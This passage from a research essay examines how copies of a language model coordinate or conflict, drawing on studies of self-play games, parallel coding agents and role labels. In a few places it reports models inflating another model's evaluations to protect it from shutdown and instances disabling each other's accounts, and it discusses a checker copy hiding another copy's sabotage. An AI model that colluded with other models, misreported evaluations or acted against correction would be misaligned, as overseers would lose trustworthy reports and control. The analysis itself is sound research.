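½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should buy at any price below about 67p. Total altruists get the same answer. For altruists who average over the copies, the two gains after tails count as a single gain of 1 − x. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and they should pay no more than 50p. At a price of 60p, copies that serve a cause should buy and these average altruists should refuse.

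The most a selfish copy should pay depends on how selfishness is defined. Suppose the two possible copies are called Beauty and Snow White, and the machine is equally likely to create either after heads. A selfish Beauty might give no weight to a world that contains only Snow White. Buying is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 = ½ − 3x/4, so her limit is again 67p. Or she could count whichever copy exists after heads as herself, which lowers her limit to 50p. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents able to change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

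Some selfish copies should therefore bet exactly as copies with a shared goal do, and an observer could not tell from their bets which kind of goal they had. The conflict between selfish copies does not show in this bet because neither gains at the other's expense.

Armstrong's argument is also less secure for selfish copies. An agent with a goal beyond its own welfare can commit its future copies to the best rule because they will share that goal. The commitment principle explicitly excludes copies with different preferences. For selfish copies, Armstrong adds a principle that lets each copy treat the other's decision as linked to its own, and notes that someone who considers only the causal effects of a choice could object.

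### A plan that one copy has reason to break

Copies come into conflict when each wants something that only one of them can have. Suppose that whoever writes the parser gets the credit if the program works. Each instance values getting the credit itself at 10 and any other outcome at 0. The shared plan still assigns the parser to instance 1 and the tests to instance 2, and both instances have their labels.

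If instance 2 writes the tests, it gets 0 whatever instance 1 does. Writing the parser gets it 10 if instance 1 writes the tests and 0 otherwise, so writing the parser is never worse and might be better. The same is true for instance 1. Both therefore write the parser and the program fails, even though each understands the plan and knows which instance it is.

If the copies' goal is "the program works", they have only a coordination problem, because each would accept either label as long as the two labels differ. Their interests conflict if each copy's goal is "I get the credit". Label 1 would then serve instance 2's goal better, so instance 2 has a reason to ignore its own label or claim to be instance 1. To fix this, a developer would have to change what instance 2 can do or what it gets, because more information won't remove the conflict.

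A small change, such as giving the tester a share of the credit worth 2, may be enough. Instance 2 then does better by writing the tests, as long as it expects instance 1 to write the parser. The copies still disagree about who should be instance 1, but each now has a reason to follow the plan.

Credit-seeking copies might also accept the original plan if they could bind themselves to it before receiving their labels. Each would have an even chance of writing the parser, so following the plan would be worth 5 on average. Once the labels arrive, instance 2 no longer gains from following the plan. UDT1.1 doesn't address this change in incentives because it gives one value to each whole history, which assumes that the copies' goal is impersonal.

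Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) make a more general argument about accidental copies of an agent in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They define an agent's "locus of self" as the largest set that contains all the information used to calculate its reward. If that information is private to one copy, the copies want the same scarce resource for themselves, and neither can perfectly control the other. If it is the same for every copy, they can be aligned, but each has to recognise the others and may accept an intruder as one of them. The argument is only a proof sketch, and copies could still cooperate a good deal without perfect control over each other.

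### Cooperation without a shared goal

Selfish copies can cooperate when each expects the other to choose as it does. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels.

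The models' written reasoning suggests that the cooperators were mostly pursuing their own payoffs. Individual gain came up often in every model's reasoning, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models more often reasoned that the other player would do whatever they did. So cooperation between copies in this game is poor evidence that they share a goal.

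This kind of reasoning is also less useful when the copies need different roles. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies who reason this way will choose the best strategy that *all* of them can follow. In the credit example without labels, that strategy is to flip a fair coin, which gives each instance 2.5 on average. Each would average 5 if someone assigned the labels at random and both followed the plan.

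### What instances do for each other

A more direct test is whether an instance will give something up for another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven work settings. In one, a model needed all the room in a queue for computing jobs to meet its deadline. A second agent then arrived and could do nothing unless the model cancelled or paused some of its jobs. Other settings tested whether a model would comfort a struggling agent or add protections to an experiment on another model.

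Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard for the other agent 48% of the time when that agent was a Claude model and 36% of the time when it came from another family. Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured its own family, but Grok 4.3 treated Grok models worse than models from other families. The 48% figure includes interactions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has different weights, so it measures regard for the Claude family and not only for copies. It also counts both kind words and real sacrifices as regard.

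The other agent's label affected Claude's behavior more than its actual identity did. In a procurement setting, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labeled as Opus 4.8, but gave them to a real Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-5.5. The intruder that Brcic and Yampolskiy describe would apparently need only to be labeled as the right model.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in groups of 9 to 25 agents. The agents had to agree on a leader or on members to remove, and nobody gained by favouring one model family. Factions formed in all 24 experiments with visible family labels and in none of the 12 without. Some of the labels were deliberately false. In the removal game with three agents from each of four families, the factions matched the false labels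 with a score of 0.58 and the real families with a score of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. So copies of one model tended to side with whoever had the same label, even if that meant siding against each other. Arbitrary colour names also produced factions.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four instances of one model play a 20-round game with a common pot. In each round, every instance received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 to the instance that gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. An instance that cared only about its own points should contribute nothing, while one that counted its copies' points as its own should contribute all 10.

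The experimenters told some groups that they were playing with "another AI agent" and others that they were playing with themselves. Instances of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to prioritise mutual benefit gave up to about 2.5 points more when correctly told that the others were Sonnet 4. Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more under the same instructions but less under selfish ones, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. In two-player games where the claim was false, three of four models gave less when their instructions favoured the collective and more when their instructions were selfish. If the models had simply counted their copies' points as their own, being told that they were playing with themselves should have raised contributions under every instruction. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons in the four-instance games were significant.

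In a larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the 25 models cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models, which is consistent with the Claude result. But favouritism can look stronger than it is when agents give up nothing by being generous. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) attributes much of the effect in its own game to a rule that agents divide ten points between two others and keep none. Cassel and colleagues' evidence is more useful because the model gave something up by helping in the queue setting.

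Even there, it is unclear why the models helped. A model might care about the other agent, be generally helpful, assume the two share a goal, or see itself and the other agent as parts of one collective.

### Same training, different instructions

Copies of a model run the same weights, so if training gives the model a lasting desire for some impersonal outcome, all of its copies will have it. Training several copies together with a joint score could also teach them to help each other.

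But the weights may contain a way of acquiring goals from the context rather than the goals themselves. A model that has learned "do what my user asks" has an indexical goal, because "my user" refers to a different person in each conversation. If a lender and a borrower each send an instance of the same model to negotiate a loan, the instances have conflicting goals, like the two nationalists, even though their training is identical.

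For an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others were there. According to a trade-press account, *When AI Agents Clash*, the instances took the resulting interference for deliberate obstruction and escalated to the point of disabling each other's accounts. Their goals need not have contained an "I" to conflict, since each required the same software to be in a different language.

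Small changes in a prompt can matter as much. In another of Cassel and colleagues' settings, agents shared limited capacity for testing software. Claude gave at close to the maximum rate when the prompt made it responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, but its giving fell to the minimum when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. Instances with the same weights could receive either prompt.

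*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) observes that developers describe at length how models should treat users but say far less about other AI agents, which may allow such effects. Shared training therefore makes copies likely to respond alike to the same instructions, but it gives much less reason to expect them to want the same outcome when their instructions differ.

### Copies with unintended goals

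The type of goal also matters if training gives a model a goal its developers didn't intend. Developers sometimes use one instance of a model to check another's work. If both instances want as many paperclips as possible, the checker has a reason to hide the other's sabotage, because it wants more paperclips no matter who makes them. If each instance wants "a high score for me", and the checker scores well by catching sabotage, it has a reason to report the other.

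Whether copies share an indexical goal depends on what "I" refers to. Suppose two instances each have the goal "I am not shut down". If "I" means the process running one conversation, the goal gives neither instance a reason to protect the other. If "I" means the weights, both want the same weights to stay in use. The copies then share the goal as they would an impersonal one, because "I" refers to the same thing for all of them.

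It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour why it protects another model. Cassel and colleagues describe a study by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluations. A model might do this because it wants both models to survive to serve a common cause, because it cares about the other model for its own sake, or because it counts the other model as itself. An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying whether the rescue helps any common cause and whether the two models have the same name. A model that cares only about the cause should stop helping when the rescue no longer serves it. A model that counts only its namesakes as itself should stop when the other model's name is different.

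Indexical goals would not reliably stop copies from working together against their developers. Selfish copies could still cooperate if each expected the others to choose as it did, as most of the models expected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or if each gained from a joint plan. Conflict among copies can also do damage, as it did when the three instances fought over the software they were supposed to be rewriting.

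## What language-model instances do when they work in parallel

Developers already run many instances of one model on a single project. In most of these systems, either one instance gives tasks to the others or the instances choose their own. Researchers have also tested copies that cannot exchange messages and have nobody to assign their tasks. Those experiments show more clearly which differences between copies are enough for them to divide the work.

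### One instance assigns the tasks

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, each with its own context. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent then decides whether to start more research or finish. In Anthropic's evaluation, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of each other but not of the lead agent.

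Each subagent receives its own task but not the whole plan, as in the task-only design. How well this works depends on how the lead agent describes the tasks. At first it often gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. Some subagents ran the same searches. Anthropic concluded that the lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

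One would expect copies to duplicate work. A vague instruction leaves each subagent to decide what to look for, and subagents with the same weights and similar instructions will often choose the same thing. Clear task boundaries leave them fewer of these choices to make.

The system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test, but this is weak evidence that the subagents coordinated well. They couldn't coordinate with each other at all, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they were working. Anthropic thinks such systems work mainly because they use more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

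No subagent has to know which subagent it is. This fits the single-agent view, but the same messages would work equally well for separate agents. The lead agent also has different weights from its subagents, so anyone who counts agents by their weights would have to count it separately.

### Instances that claim their own tasks

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment from early 2026 that had no lead agent. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 instances of Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The instances shared their code through Git, a system that records changes and merges the work of several programmers. They divided the work in four steps:

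1. An instance picks a task and claims it by adding a text file, named after the task, to a shared folder.
2. If two instances claim the same task, Git forces the second one to pick another.
3. The instance does the work, merges in the others' changes, uploads its own and removes the file.
4. A surrounding program starts a new session with an empty context, and the cycle repeats.

In most cases, an instance picked the problem that seemed most obvious to do next. Copies that choose this way are likely to choose the same problem, so they need something external to break the tie. Git does this by accepting the first claim and rejecting the second. Only one copy receives the rejection, so the two can then act differently.

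The claim file names a task but not the instance working on it. Other instances take the file to mean that someone is already doing the task. The instance that wrote the file must not conclude that another instance has the task, or it would abandon its own work. Defenders of the first-person view can say that this instance believes "I am the one working on this". Sceptics can say that the record of creating the file in its context is enough to keep it working. A new session with an empty context has no such record. If it found a file left by an earlier session, it couldn't tell from the file alone whether any instance was still doing the task.

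This method worked while there were many separate problems to solve. It failed when the instances tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because that was effectively one giant task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes, so running sixteen instances was no better than running one.

Carlini's solution was a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler. The instances could now find and fix different bugs in different files.

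The random choice of files gave the instances different inputs, much as private random numbers do, but it didn't assign them roles. Each instance could simply want the kernel to work, notice a bug and fix it. Like Herman's reasons for closing the door, these reasons contain no reference to the agent, but the copies still divided the work because they saw different bugs.

The instances produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000, and the code could compile the kernel for three kinds of processor. Carlini did not run a comparison using another way of dividing the work, so the project shows that claiming tasks can work but not that it works better than assigning them.

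Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried both methods. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the agents initially had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock prevented two agents from taking the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Even when the lock worked, it limited how much the agents could do.

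Willison's (2026) note, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes the hierarchy Cursor ended up with. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, and workers carried them out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether the project was complete.

Carlini's instances seem to have had less trouble claiming tasks, possibly because each task had its own file, whereas Cursor's agents all had to update the same one. The Cursor project is also weaker evidence about copies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of agents from different providers working together, so some of the differences between its agents may have come from their weights.

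### A role label needs a rule

In these projects the instances could read each other's work or receive tasks from a planner. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests instances that can do neither. In its main test, two instances of a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B, have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. At each step both choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. They collect both targets if their choices differ and nothing if their choices match, so they can finish in four steps if they never choose the same target.

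The experimenters varied a role label ("leader" or "follower") and a method, added to the prompt, for dividing the targets. The method is for each instance to work out whether the targets have to be divided or shared, put them in an order that the other instance could also arrive at, and take the part that matches its label.

The clearest results come from tests at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable continuation. This leaves two instances with the same input almost no way to differ. The percentages show how often the pair collected every target:

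| | No label | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with the dividing method | 0.7% | 100% |

The top row comes from the version with coloured balls. Each entry in the bottom row covers 150 episodes spread over three versions of the task.

The two results without a label are what the theory of symmetry breaking predicts. The failure with a label and an ordinary prompt is more informative, because the two instances had different inputs but still chose the same target, and after a clash both changed their choice in the same way. An instance may well have believed "I am the leader", but the word "leader" gave it no reason to prefer one target to another. So even if a first-person belief is necessary for taking a role, it isn't sufficient. The instances also need a shared plan that connects each label with a different job.

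The wording of the labels also affected performance. When Yuan and colleagues replaced "leader" and "follower" with "A0" and "A1", success at temperature 0 fell from 100% to 92.7%, and the share of steps in which the pair collected nothing rose from 9.3% to 24.4%. Both pairs distinguish the instances equally well, but "leader" may make it more obvious who should take the first target on the list.

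If each instance picked at random from the remaining targets, the pair would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, so a success rate near 100% hardly beats chance. The chance of a clash would be 1/8 with eight targets left, then 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2, and the pair would need about 5.7 steps on average. The low success rates show that copies did much worse than chance because they favoured the same targets. With labels, an ordinary prompt and a temperature of 0.7, they finished only 41% of episodes.

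The share of wasted steps is a better test. Random choice wastes between 24% and 30% of steps, depending on how one averages over episodes. The leader and follower that used the dividing method at temperature 0 wasted far fewer, but A0 and A1 did little or no better than random. Yuan and colleagues calculate that copies choosing independently with the same probabilities have at most a 27% chance of finishing in four steps, the minimum.

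Another approach is for each instance to predict the other's choice and respond to it. But two copies can easily make the same prediction. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both switch to the blue one and clash. Predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the instances had to choose different targets, but over 90% of the time when they had to choose the same one. At a temperature of 0.7, pairs that predicted each other's choices finished 73% of episodes, compared with 99% for pairs that used the dividing method.

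All this evidence comes from models with 9 to 35 billion weights. Larger models might work out how to use the labels without an added method.

### Knowing that the partner is a copy

An instance could also use the knowledge that its partner is the same model. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, leave it off, remove the wall (which reduces the payoff by 5), or end the game for a payoff of 1. A correct guess earns the pair 10, a wrong guess loses them 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5.

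The light could mean "cat" or "dog". The players earn 10 if they use the same code and lose 10 if they use different ones. If these outcomes are equally likely, signalling and then guessing earns 0 on average. Players without an agreed code should therefore remove the wall, which earns a certain 5.

The experimenters asked each model for its move 100 times in the same situation. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the experimenters added to the prompt that the other player was an identical instance of the same model, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so he can't do better on average than by declining to guess and taking 0.5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall over 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but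 only about half the time after the same addition to the prompt.

The information could have helped. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", even without the added sentence, and it coordinated well with itself. Shared weights can therefore supply a code if the model reliably prefers one. GPT-5.2 had no reliable preference but behaved as if it did.

Each prompt included a label such as "You are Alice", so none of these instances was confused about its role. In the terms of the first-person view, GPT-5.2 gained another belief about itself, "my partner is a copy of me", and coordinated worse. The pair lacked a shared rule connecting the light with the animals.

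GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also played copies of themselves in nine small games, and Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates for both models in seven of them. In one of the games, two players at opposite ends of a tunnel have to swap places, but part of the tunnel is only wide enough for one. If both enter that part at the same moment, neither moves, so one has to go first.

A short instruction to players to avoid arbitrary conventions reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. But copies that have to divide work often need an arbitrary convention, such as "leader first". When Yuan and colleagues gave the same instruction to copies that had to divide targets, the copies finished 57% of episodes, compared with 41% with an ordinary prompt and 99% with the dividing method.

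Newer models do not consistently do better. With more reasoning before each move, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in a wider range of games. The researchers told each instance that the other players were running the same model, allowed no messages, and ran each two-player game 12 to 30 times. A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, −1 means the worst, and 0 means the result of the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy. In a simple game where two players must choose different options, that strategy is to toss a fair coin.

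Copies did best when they only had to make the same choice. Even some small models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in games where both players gain by choosing the same cooperative action. The Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used also rewards copies for making the same choice, which may be why information about similarity helped there.

The copies did worst in games that required them to choose *different* options. Several small models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5, which is much worse than tossing coins. Two larger commercial models did well, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

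In the simplest version of the game, two copies with the same input can't do better on average than by tossing coins, which scores 0, so something must have distinguished the copies that scored high. The experimenters queried the instances as Players 1 and 2, so each could probably tell which player it was. But Sinishaw and colleagues attribute other models' failures partly to the lack of a player index, and without an index the successes would be unexplained. Unless we know what each copy saw, we can't treat the high scores as evidence that copies can divide roles just by reasoning about each other.

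Larger groups did worse. Eleven small models also played games between teams of two or three instances. When each instance had three options, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The commercial models were not tested in these games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether their success would carry over to teams.

### Copies that can try again

Copies that clash once may be able to learn from it. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) put instances in a ring and asked each to choose whichever of two colours its neighbours were not using. Each ring had an odd number of instances, so at least two neighbours always had to match. If all the instances have the same colour and switch at once, they match again, and this can continue forever.

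Each instance saw its own number, its neighbours' numbers and colours, and private notes that it had written in earlier rounds. The experimenters ran each setting five times for 15 rounds. In the scores below, 100 means that the group had the fewest possible clashes throughout, and 0 means that it did no better than at the start:

| Ring size | o3 | GPT-4.1 Nano | Random colours | Program that updates 30% of the time |
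|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.5 | 1.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 4.4 | 54.4 | 80.0 |
| 11 | 69.9 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 83.2 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, did far worse than random choice because its instances kept switching together. The reasoning model o3 did clearly better than random choice only on the largest ring. With five runs, the differences on the smaller rings mean little. Its instances were better at stopping once they had found a good arrangement. A simple program that had a 30% chance of reconsidering its colour in each round beat o3 on every ring.

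The notes show that o3's instances began with the rule of choosing a colour that no neighbour was using. After several failures, some decided to wait a turn before switching, which let the group escape the loop. Waiting doesn't help if every instance waits at once, so the escape depended on differences between the instances, such as chance variation in their output and different histories of clashes.

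All the instances had different numbers from the start, but most models made no use of them. In a smaller follow-up test, an instance of GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used them, and the group broke the symmetry. Under the rule, when everyone keeps matching, the instance with the smallest number switches and the others stay. Following it takes more than a fixed response to each number, because 2 is the smallest number in some groups and not in others. An instance has to compare its own number with its neighbours' and apply the result to its own choice. This is close to the connecting role that Ismael and Pollock give to "I", although a name linked to action might also fill that role.

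Following a method was easier for a model than inventing one. The smaller model o3-mini consistently failed on the ring of three, but it succeeded in two of three trials when Parsaee and colleagues gave it the strategies that o3 had written.

### Different inputs that don't identify the reader

One of Yuan and colleagues' experiments bears more directly on whether copies need first-person beliefs. They returned to the ordinary prompt, with which labelled copies had mostly failed to divide the targets. This time they showed one of the two instances the target list in reverse order and noted in the prompt that the orders might differ. The success rate rose from 41% to 95%.

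Presumably each instance still tended to choose the target at the top of its list, which now differed between instances. The lists contained no information about which instance was reading them. This result fits the impersonal view well, because the copies took complementary actions with the same goal and apparently the same habit of choosing. The instances did have labels, but these had been of little use before. A defender of the first-person view could say that each instance was acting on the thought "this is first on *my* list". On Prosser's account, the instance need only represent the target as being at the top, without representing whose list it is.

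However, these copies chose different targets because one list was reversed, not because they were following a plan that gave them different roles. In another version of the task, both instances had to choose the same target to collect it. When they had the same list, copies with the ordinary prompt succeeded in 97% of episodes. When one list was reversed, they never succeeded because they still chose different targets.

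Copies with labels and the dividing method were more flexible. With one list reversed, they succeeded in 99% of episodes when they had to choose different targets and in 93% when they had to choose the same one. Their choices depended on both the task and what distinguished them. An instance that can use its label for one task and ignore it for another is a better candidate for having a belief about its role than one that always starts at the top of a list.

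Even so, the success rate would be the same whether the instance believes "I am the leader" or only connects the word "leader" with its choices when the task requires a division. The success rate also barely separates the flexible copies, which divided the targets 99% of the time, from the copies that just read different lists, which did so 95% of the time.
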